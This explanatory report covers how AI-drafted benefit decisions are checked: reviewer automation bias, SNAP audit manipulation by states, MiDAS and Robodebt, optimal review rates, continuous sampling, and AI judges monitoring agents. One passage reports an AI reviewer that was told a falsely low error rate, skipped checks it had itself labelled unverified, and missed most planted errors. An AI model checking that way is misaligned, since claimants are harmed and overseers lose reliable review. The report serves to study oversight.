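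The nursing experiment shows how much a display can influence reviewers. The screen showed the AI's estimate as a solid red bar. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the notes about the patient's data had very little influence beside the bar, even when they did not support the estimate. Making the bar less prominent might help more than training nurses to read the notes.

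In the pathology experiment, the AI had given a low confidence score to all six slides on which it missed a cancer. The score was on the screen, and the researchers had explained it in a written guide and a video tutorial. Some less experienced pathologists still followed the AI's diagnosis. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for such cases, but they did not test one.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check independently. For example, a reviewer in a benefits office who has to search three systems for a payslip may approve a draft they would have corrected if the payslip had appeared beside it.

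Researchers can separate the effects of model error and reviewer behaviour only if they vary them independently. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no time limit, but the groups saw different cases. Any difference between the groups could come from the time limit or the cases, and the researchers did not attribute it to either.

The office could randomly assign drafts to its old screen or to a new one that shows the payslip, while keeping the reviewers and the time per case the same. If the new screen raised the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the office would need about 150 wrong drafts on each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its reviewers see about 20 wrong drafts a month, so the test would take 15 months unless the office reviewed more cases or added seeded errors.

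## What happened in public benefit systems

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food, has used random audits to measure its errors for decades. State agencies decide who is eligible and how much each household gets, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) pays for the benefits. Caseworkers prepare these decisions, so SNAP's error rate does not measure AI performance. But its audit is the closest real equivalent to the one the benefits office needs, and for several years many states distorted the results.

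### How SNAP counts errors

Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP. Reviewers go through each case file, interview the household and check its circumstances against other sources, so they can find errors that the file doesn't show. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, the states together review about 50,000 cases a year, and federal reviewers recheck about half of them. In 2012, when 22.3 million households received SNAP, a sample of that size would have covered about one household in 450.

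The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits paid, so overpaying one household does not offset underpaying another. APHSA, an association of state agencies, points out that because the rate is based on dollars, a few large errors can outweigh hundreds of small cases that the state handled correctly. An award can also be right when the state approves it and wrong by the time a reviewer looks at it. The rate does not count people whom a state wrongly refused, because the sample contains only households that receive benefits.

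USDA also ignores any error at or below a threshold, which was $57 a month in fiscal year 2025 and $58 in 2026. If each of the benefits office's 4,180 silent errors changed a payment by $50, an audit with this threshold would report an error rate of zero, even if the AI had misapplied the same rule in every case.

Changes to the threshold also make it harder to compare years. The threshold was $5 until 1999, $25 in 2011, $50 in 2013 and $37 in 2014. The reported national rate fell from 3.80% in 2011 to 3.20% in 2013, then rose to 3.66% in 2014, according to *Statement of Gil Harden* (Harden, 2017), Senate testimony by an official in USDA's internal watchdog. The threshold changes alone would have moved the rate in the same directions, but other things also changed in those years.

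In June, USDA (2026) published the latest national payment error rate, which was 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. Most of these errors are unintentional, such as a mistyped wage or a household forgetting to report a change in income.

### What the error rate will cost states

Under a 2025 law, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of their benefit costs from October 2027. The schedule in the table comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026), and the count of states comes from Brookings, a research institute.

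| Payment error rate | Share of benefit costs the state pays | States in this band in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | 15%, but starting at least a year later | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

For the first year, each state can use the lower of its 2025 and 2026 rates. Because the worst performers get a delay, a state at 13.2% whose rate did not improve in 2026 would start paying 15% of its benefit costs in October 2027, while a state at 13.4% would pay nothing for at least another year.

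On 6 December 2026, leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees published a bill that would delay the whole cost-sharing scheme until fiscal year 2030, according to *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026). The bill had not become law when the report appeared the next day.

Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, find that random variation alone will also make the share of benefits each state pays swing considerably from year to year. A rough calculation shows why. If 53 agencies divide 50,000 reviews equally, each has about 940. If the error rate were a simple share of cases, a state with a true rate of 5.5% would have about a one in four chance of measuring 6% or more. If it paid out $2 billion a year in benefits, that result would cost it $100 million.

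### How states lowered the rate without improving decisions

In 2015, the USDA Office of Inspector General published an audit of how eight states measured their errors. In all eight, private consultants or "error review committees" had worked on cases in which the state's own reviewers had found an error, aiming to reduce or remove the error before the state reported it.

One method was to look for a second error that offset the first. In one case, a household had received too much because its income was higher than it had reported. The reviewer worked with the household to find unclaimed prescription costs, which raised the amount it was due. Another method was to collect more payslips than usual and average them, hoping to get a lower income figure. In one case this cut an error from $91 to $74. In another, a consultant recommended averaging child support over a longer period and asking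 the household about possible childcare expenses. The error fell from $164 to $84.

Some of those expenses may have been real, and reviewers might have produced a more accurate rate by looking for them in every case. The bias arose because they looked only in cases where they had already found an error, which is also the flaw in discrepant analysis of medical tests. USDA also prohibited reviewers from looking for unreported expenses to offset an error.

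One state sent 53 cases to its committee, which reduced or removed the error in 16, lowering the state's reported error rate from 3.45% to 2.91%. If the benefits office's auditors found 19 errors in 500 decisions and a committee then dismissed the same proportion of them, about 13 would remain and the reported rate would fall from 3.8% to 2.7%.

Seven of the eight states hired a consultant at state level, and their reported error rates fell by an average of 55% between the year before and the year after, or 52% when adjusted for the national trend. Wisconsin's rate fell from 7.38% to 1.11% and Texas's from 6.90% to 2.13%. The USDA agency that runs SNAP objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. The inspector general replied that they had found no evidence that training, better computer systems or wider data matching explained such sudden drops.

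Federal reviewers were supposed to catch this kind of manipulation by rechecking a subsample of each state's cases, but they relied partly on what the states gave them. According to Harden, one consultant recommended that states leave verifying information out of the documents they sent to USDA, and that their reviewers ask leading questions and discourage households from cooperating so that the state could drop an error case from the sample. When the inspector general's staff examined 60 cases, they judged the state's result unsupported, questionable or inaccurate in 27.

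States had a financial reason to accept this advice. They ran the audits that USDA used to judge them, and USDA paid bonuses for low error rates and charged penalties for high ones. Four of the seven states received bonuses totalling over $15 million shortly after they hired a consultant. One state's SNAP director told the auditors that bias was inevitable when states competed for bonus money. In 1987, a National Academy panel had warned of this conflict of interest and recommended that only federal staff do the reviews.

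The problem came to light partly because state employees raised concerns about the consultants, according to the Department of Justice, and a whistleblower's complaint led to an investigation. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million and admitted using a consultant to review error cases. By the time Louisiana settled, the Department of Justice had recovered over $36 million from five state agencies, a consulting firm and its owner.

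USDA meanwhile examined all 53 state agencies. Its briefing on the results, *SNAP QC Update*, describes "unacceptable bias" in the error rates and a plan to assign corrected rates to some states. In the end, USDA could not validate the data from 42 of the agencies and published no national rate for 2015, as its *SNAP Payment Error Rates* explains. Nobody knows what share of SNAP payments was wrong that year, although the states had reviewed tens of thousands of cases.

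USDA rewrote its guidance, retrained state and federal staff, and required states with faulty procedures to commit to corrective plans. In 2018, Congress mandated new rules to ensure valid statistics and provide oversight of consultant contracts, and that mandate is now in the U.S. Code. USDA (2021) issued interim rules to meet it. USDA later proposed further changes but withdrew them in January 2025 (PolicyRisk, *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System; Withdrawal*, 2025).

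States still do the first review, and they now have more to gain from a low error rate. Between 2004 and the 2015 audit, USDA paid states a total of about $220 million in bonuses and charged them about $27 million in penalties. Under cost-sharing, a single large state could owe more than either total in a year. The new rules may prevent a repeat, but they have not yet been tested with that much money at stake.

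### A simulation of AI flags before payment

States can also lower the rate by catching errors before they pay. In November 2026, Alex Chohlas-Wood of New York University simulated this with SNAP's audit data in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. The simulation compares three ways for an experienced reviewer to check caseworkers' decisions.

- **Risk scores.** A statistical model trained on audits from 2022 and 2023 ranks the 2024 cases by their chance of containing an error. The reviewer spends 10 minutes on each part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in it.
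- **AI flags.** A language model compares the documents, the caseworker's entries and the calculations, and points to specific discrepancies. The reviewer spends 5 minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors.
- **Both combined.** The reviewer checks all the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searches cases without flags.

The AI's performance is assumed throughout this work, because no AI read any case files. The audit data list each error and its cause, and Chohlas-Wood assumed from the cause whether an AI could have detected the error. The simulation then flagged a random 80% of the detectable errors and added enough false flags to make up a fifth of all flags.

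In the simulation, the AI cannot flag income that a household never declared, however good the AI is, because a payslip that nobody submitted cannot contradict anything in the file. Reviewers who search the case in the ordinary way can still find such income.

In the data, 27 jurisdictions had error rates of 6% or more. Combined review brought 26 of them below 6%, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and combined review could do this, risk scores alone took a median of about seven times as much reviewer time. Combined review also uses risk scores and ordinary searches, so this comparison does not show that AI flags alone would take one-seventh of the time.

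The kind of error strongly affected the results in California and Massachusetts. Using AI flags alone, California reached the target with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores required. In Massachusetts, reviewers found all the detectable errors, but the state's error rate was still above 6%.

Chohlas-Wood also varied the AI's detection rate and the reviewers' correction rate separately.

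| Assumption changed | Jurisdictions below 6% with AI flags alone | Jurisdictions below 6% with combined review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI can detect only policy, data-entry and calculation errors | 14 | 25 |
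| AI can also detect undeclared and false information | 27 | 27 |

With AI flags alone, the catch rate is the AI's detection rate multiplied by the reviewers', so the same proportional improvement in either helps equally. Even perfect detection of the detectable errors adds only two jurisdictions. Giving the AI information that households did not provide, such as payroll records, might therefore help more than making it better at reading files.

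In combined review, poor correction does slightly more harm than poor detection. Once the AI has flagged something in a case, reviewers check only the flag, so if they wrongly dismiss a real error, nobody looks at the case again. If the AI misses the error and flags nothing else, the case can still get an ordinary search.

The sevenfold difference depends heavily on how successfully and quickly reviewers work without flags. If ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%, risk scores alone would cost 2.8 times as much as combined review. If searches took 5 minutes per part of the case instead of 10, the ratio would be 3.5. A state described in the paper found that experienced caseworkers could check earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for the same checks. The true difference may be well below sevenfold, although combined review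 remained cheaper in most jurisdictions in every scenario tested.

Several of the simulation's assumptions favour the AI. The costs exclude building the system and connecting it to state records. Simulated reviewers check every flag with equal care, even though one in five is false, and they never change a correct payment because of a false flag. The experiments on reviewer behaviour give reasons to doubt both assumptions about reviewers. The simulated target also does not count refusals, so a state could reach it while turning away more eligible people.

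A pilot could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Chohlas-Wood suggests first comparing an AI's flags with independent human assessments of the same cases, then measuring how quickly and accurately reviewers handle the flags in their normal work.

### Fraud findings in Michigan and debts in Australia

Michigan and Australia instead automated decisions about whether people had been overpaid, without using machine learning. Michigan's system applied fixed rules to benefit claims and employers' reports. Australia's compared benefit records with tax records and then did simple arithmetic.

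Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its system, MiDAS, in October 2013. When a claim conflicted with an employer's report, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer in time, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud, demand repayment and add a penalty of up to four times the amount.

By August 2015, MiDAS had issued about 40,000 fraud findings with no human involvement and about 22,600 more with some staff involvement. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refunds or part of their wages. After claimants sued, the agency re-examined the findings. By 2017, it had concluded that about 85% of the fully automatic findings and 44% of those involving staff were wrong, and some had stood for more than three years.

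Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the cases they handled could have differed from the others. More than four in ten findings were wrong even when staff were involved.

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and expanded the following year. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed unemployment benefit for six months. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so their benefits look like overpayments. Officials had previously done more to check such discrepancies, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to produce payslips that could be years old, and if they did not, the scheme used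 the average.

Complaints became widespread in late 2016, and tribunal members began to reject averaged debts in 2017. Each ruling settled one person's debt and left the method in use. The government abandoned averaging only in November 2019, the month it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020, it agreed to refund about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts. The refunds covered debts based on averaging whether or not the person had been overpaid, so they do not show how many people owed money.

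The Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. Officials who knew of that advice could tell the method was faulty without an audit, though an audit could have shown them how many people it affected.

The Michigan and Australian schemes both let an accusation stand when the person did not reply. An office that counts every unchallenged AI decision as correct makes the same mistake of treating silence as agreement. The schemes' error rates can't be used to estimate how often a language model would be wrong, though, because both schemes applied fixed rules to every case.

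A very small audit would have exposed MiDAS's errors. Someone who independently re-decided ten of its automatic fraud findings, chosen at random, would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least five wrong. The holiday-pay mistake is much rarer, so the benefits office needs about 1,000 reviews for a 95% chance of catching it.

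## How much to review and which cases

The benefits office can reduce its 388 silent errors a month by reviewing more drafts, choosing them better or improving the model. Doubling random review to 1,000 drafts leaves 376 errors. If a risk score can pick out 500 drafts that contain a fifth of the errors, reviewing those instead of a random 500 leaves 352 errors with no extra work. Halving the model's error rate leaves 194, provided that reviewers catch the remaining errors as often as before.

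| Policy | Drafts reviewed a month | Corrections | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 500 | 12 | 388 |
| Random 5%, catch rate raised to 90% | 500 | 18 | 382 |
| Random 10% | 1,000 | 24 | 376 |
| 400 riskiest and 100 random | 500 | 40 | 360 |
| Riskiest 5% | 500 | 48 | 352 |
| Random 5%, model error rate halved | 500 | 6 | 194 |
| Every draft | 10,000 | 240 | 160 |

Targeted review also spoils fewer correct drafts for each error it fixes. At a wrongful override rate of 2.5%, random review would spoil as many drafts as it corrects, while reviewing the riskiest 500 would correct 48 and spoil about 10.

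### Why some reviews should stay random

A risk score can miss whole kinds of error. If the office trains it on past corrections, it will give higher scores to drafts with the kinds of mistake that reviewers already catch. (The SNAP simulation avoids this problem because its scores come from random audits.) Reviewers seldom correct the holiday-pay mistake, so the score may rate the affected drafts as safe. Reviewers who check only the riskiest 500 drafts each month would then never see the mistake. If they also check 100 random drafts a month, they have a 95% chance of catching it within about ten months. If all 500 reviews were random, reaching the same chance would take about two months.

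A score can also stop working, for example after an update to the AI changes which drafts go wrong. Suppose the riskiest 500 drafts now contain 20 errors instead of 80, no more than any other 500. Silent errors rise from 352 to 388 a month, but corrections fall from 48 to 12, which looks like an improvement. An office that also reviews random drafts can detect the problem by comparing the share of drafts corrected in each group. If the shares are the same, the score no longer identifies riskier drafts.

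If the office uses 100 of the 500 reviews for randomly chosen drafts, it makes about 8 fewer corrections a month, but it can estimate how many errors the unflagged drafts contain.

### How long to check each draft

Lijo calculates how much checking is worthwhile if the aim is to minimise the total time that people spend, including the time they later spend dealing with missed errors. The model treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and an error that gets through costs D minutes later. With a model error rate of e, the expected time for each draft is:

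V + e × [R × (1 − exp(−V/κ)) + D × exp(−V/κ)]

One more minute of checking saves about e × (D − R)/κ × exp(−V/κ) minutes later. This saving is largest at the start and shrinks as the search goes on, so checking is worthwhile only if the saving starts above one minute, which requires e to be above κ/(D − R). In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average (κ), repairing it takes 10 (R), and missing it loses 600 (D), so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

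When the model's error rate e is above the threshold, the best checking time V is κ × ln(e/threshold). This much checking reduces the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer has missed, e × exp(−V/κ), to exactly the threshold. The silent error rate is then 0.85%, regardless of e. A better model therefore saves checking time but does not make the decisions more accurate unless its error rate is below the threshold.

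| Model error rate | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Silent errors in 10,000 drafts | Checking time for 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 11.2 minutes | 89% | 85 | 1,870 hours |
| 4% | 7.8 minutes | 79% | 85 | 1,290 hours |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 | 720 hours |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 | 140 hours |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 50 | None |

With these costs, the benefits office should check each draft for nearly eight minutes, far more than it does now. Halving the time reviewers need to find an error, from 5 minutes to 2.5, would lower the best checking time at a 4% error rate to 5.6 minutes and reduce silent errors from 85 to 42.

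The answer depends heavily on whose time the office counts. If it counts only the hour that its own staff spend on a successful appeal, D is 60 minutes and the threshold rises to 10%. The office would then not check a model with a 4% error rate at all, because the calculation leaves out all the harm an error does to the claimant.

### The cost of trusting a model too much

A reviewer who underestimates the model's error rate will stop checking too soon. Suppose the true rate is 4%, but the office's managers see corrections to 2.4% of reviewed drafts and take that as the error rate. In Lijo's example, they would set the checking time at 5.2 minutes instead of 7.8, and silent errors in 10,000 drafts would rise from 85 to 141.

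In general, if people underestimate the error rate by a factor of m, they save κ × ln m minutes of checking per draft but let through m times as many errors. That is (m − 1) × κ/(D − R) extra errors per draft. Each adds D − R minutes compared with finding and repairing it in review, so together they add (m − 1) × κ minutes. The net loss is κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft.

Underestimating the error rate by a factor of ten therefore saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but loses 45 minutes later, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating it by a factor of ten wastes only about 7 minutes. The 33.5-minute loss applies only if the model's true error rate is above 8.5%. Below that, someone who underestimates it by a factor of ten does not check at all, and the loss is smaller.

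### How many clean checks justify stopping

The office could stop checking if it knew that the model's error rate was below 0.85%. Lijo calculates, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, that showing this with 95% confidence takes 352 checks in a row that find no errors. If checkers catch only 60% of errors, it takes 588.

Even good models often fail this test. A model with an error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, has only about a one in four chance of producing 352 correct drafts in a row. An office that allowed a few errors in a larger sample would reject fewer good models.

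The checks must also cover the same kind of work. Finding no errors in several hundred wage claims would not show that the AI handles disability supplements correctly, and an update to the AI could make the earlier checks irrelevant.

### When the model of checking fails

The constant silent error rate of 0.85% depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with checking time. When Lijo tried two other curves for that growth, the silent error rate changed as the model improved, and the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate. Over-trust still made the work faster and less accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons, and it made no difference in the other.

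Lijo also assumes that the reviewer keeps reviewing for the planned time even after finding an error. If the reviewer stops at the first error, slightly more errors go undetected with better models. The silent error rate is 0.60% when the model is wrong 30% of the time and 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

The model also assumes that a draft contains at most one important error and that a reviewer never runs out of things to check. In practice, reviewers reach the end of a file, and if they can check every figure in a draft, silent errors can fall to zero.

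### AI reviewers with wrong information about the error rate

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures from company filings, and some had one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so looking up all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

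When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more figures as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none in about three quarters of the briefs. At 10% and above, it checked all nine.

Lijo then used 40 briefs, 12 of which contained an error. When the reviewer was told the true error rate of 30%, it corrected all 12. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 briefs and missed 9 of the 12 errors. Based on the times given in its instructions, checking less saved 21 minutes per brief, but the missed errors lost 135 minutes per brief. The reviewer still corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the mistake, so it had not become worse at recognising errors.

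Lijo warned the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did little to help. The reviewer still missed 7 of the 12 errors. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment also suggests that checking many drafts briefly catches more errors than checking a few fully, for the same number of lookups. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups per draft, one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. At those rates, nine lookups spread over nine drafts would catch nearly three times as many errors as nine lookups on a single draft. A benefits office might also catch more errors by having reviewers check the most doubtful figure in many drafts, as long as opening each case takes little time.

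Lijo tested only one AI model on one kind of task and told it the costs explicitly. People seldom have such instructions, so the experiment is better evidence about automated checking than about caseworkers.

### Continuous sampling

An office can also let the results of its reviews determine how much it reviews. Factories have done this since 1943, when the American engineer Harold Dodge published a plan for inspecting items on a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes how it works:

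1. Inspect every item until a set number in a row, i, have no defects.
2. Then inspect only a random share, s, of the items.
3. After finding a defect, go back to inspecting every item.

If the error rate e is stable and inspectors find every defect, in the long run they inspect a share F = s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − e)^i] of the items. Suppose the benefits office requires 100 clean drafts in a row (i) and then reviews 5% (s). At its error rate of 4%, flawless reviewers would check 76% of drafts and leave 97 silent errors a month. If the model got worse, they would check more drafts, and if it improved, it would make fewer errors, so in the long run silent errors could never exceed about 1.5% of decisions, whatever the model's error rate.

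This limit disappears if reviewers miss errors. They leave wrong drafts uncorrected and reach 100 apparently clean drafts sooner, which ends full review too early. To allow for this, e × c replaces e in the formula for F.

| Catch rate | Drafts checked a month | Silent errors a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7,570 | 97 |
| 60% | 3,740 | 310 |
| 31% | 1,550 | 381 |

At a 60% catch rate, the silent error rate is 3.1%, about twice the limit the plan is supposed to guarantee. If the reviewers had kept checking 76% of drafts, they would have left 218 silent errors instead of 310. The least careful reviewers also get the lightest workload, because they find the fewest reasons to return to full review.

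The plan has no advantage over random review while the error rate is constant. Checking a random 37% of drafts every month would also leave 310 errors. The plan helps when the error rate changes, because reviewers automatically check more after it rises. But a sudden change can also weaken the guarantee. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a different limit still holds if the error rate is unstable. In the extreme case, where errors arrive as if an "evil demon" had timed them to escape inspection, Hryniewicz's formula gives this office a limit of 15.8% instead of 1.5%, even with flawless reviewers.

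Dodge's plan also makes the workload uneven. At a 60% catch rate, the office would switch from sampling to full review about eight times a month, and each period of full review would last about 430 drafts on average. Later versions switch less readily. One returns to full review only if a second defect turns up soon after the first.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), an industrial standard that also covers data and records, allows these plans only where enough staff are available for rapid full inspection. While a crew inspects every item, other staff recheck a sample to see how effective the crew is, and each plan sets out what to do if they find a defect that the crew passed. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be to audit a sample of approved drafts before relying on 100 clean reviews in a row.

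### Links to the evidence

Review may achieve little when staff have too much to do, as in a Los Angeles court that handles debt-collection lawsuits. If someone does not respond to such a lawsuit, the company suing them can ask to win without a contest, through a default judgment. Before granting one, court staff have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average about 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff spend about four minutes on each case. Research assistants who applied the researchers' guidelines took 14 minutes.

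The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award and 32% needed amendments first. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases there, so few people are likely to point out such errors.

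Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant to help staff check more in less time. It judges whether a case meets each requirement, quotes the evidence and links to the page it came from. They tested it with 66 law students, half of whom worked without it. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged across requirements, and took 26% less time. They caught 75 of 89 defects, while students without it caught 67. Six of the eight extra catches concerned a single requirement, that the company must not request more than it had asked for in its original complaint. The difference in wrongful rejections was larger. On the five requirements that had any defects, students with the assistant rejected about 70 sound items, while the others rejected about 128.

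The AI assistant saved students the most time (34%) when they had to search several pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. It saved only about 7% when the evidence was all in one place. Students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some in cases that people working alone had judged correctly.

The study tested an assistant with links against no assistant, so it doesn't show how much the links contributed. The students were also new to this work and had more than twice as much time as court staff. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff keep opening the links once they are used to the assistant.

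A display that makes checking faster can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display to help people check the work of an AI agent that browses the web. It listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with it than with the old display, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, and displays that emphasised the process made this worse.

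### AI checkers

A second AI can check every draft and send the suspicious ones to people. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), six AI models judged records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty records by copying correct ones and planting a single error in each copy, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. The main score was the share of faulty records that a judge flagged minus the share of correct ones it flagged.

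Judges needed to see the evidence. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct records and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full record of the agent's actions and the hospital system's responses, the average score was 0.75. In a benefits office, an AI checker that reads only the award letter would probably have the same weakness as a person who reads only the letter.

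Combining all six judges raised the score only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Adding a different kind of checker helped more. A program that applied fixed rules to the full hospital record caught 71% of the errors, a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, and the two methods together caught 97%. The judges caught every wrong medical code and the program caught none, but the program caught 70% of the cases in which an agent had misreported a value, compared with 35% for the judges. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which a judge had passed a record as safe, and nine included a note that the reported value contradicted the record.

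The 97% may be too optimistic for real errors, because the program's rules covered several of the kinds of mistake that Ghafouri planted. A benefits office could still combine methods in the same way. A simple program could recalculate every award and list the supplements the claimant might qualify for, while a language model compared the draft with the documents.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), combining AI systems helped much more. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems or configurations review them. The best caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. Running the same model again did not reveal further errors, so the gain came from using different systems. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it and did not measure false alarms, whereas Ghafouri's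 score subtracts them.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. AI checkers may catch more omissions if a rule specifies what should be present. Ghafouri's program caught all 38 skipped laboratory tests because its rules required a test before certain orders. With a list of possible supplements, the benefits office's checkers could likewise look for any that a letter leaves out.

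### The workload that AI checkers create

Someone has to deal with everything that AI checkers flag. Litvak's best system made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to catch 71 errors. All the systems together caught 93 errors but made 3,641 comments, including duplicates, so catching 22 more errors took about seven times as many comments. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct.

False alarms make up a larger share of warnings when errors are rarer. Ghafouri calculates that 63% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 5% of records contained an error, but only 25% if 1% did. If an office's drafting model made fewer errors, reviewers would therefore spend more of their time on false alarms and might start to dismiss warnings without looking closely.

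One of the leading judges flagged 85% of faulty records and 3% of correct ones. If a checker did as well in the benefits office, it would flag 340 wrong drafts and 288 correct ones each month. The reviewers have time for 500 of these 628 drafts. If they chose the 500 at random and kept their 60% catch rate, they would correct about 162 errors and leave 238. When they check the riskiest drafts instead, they leave 352.

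That is the best result in this section for 500 reviews without a better drafting model, but real errors may be harder to detect than planted ones. A checker that misread the holiday-pay rule the same way as the drafting AI would pass all 50 affected drafts every month. The office would still need random reviews to find errors like these.

### What EU law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits are high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to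 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 sets no minimum review rate and does not require anyone to measure a catch rate. Its most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 15 requires providers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but not how accurate the people who check its output are. A regulator might ask for evidence that oversight is effective, and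 a measured catch rate would be an obvious way to provide it. But an office could give its reviewers training, authority and an override button without finding out how many errors they miss.
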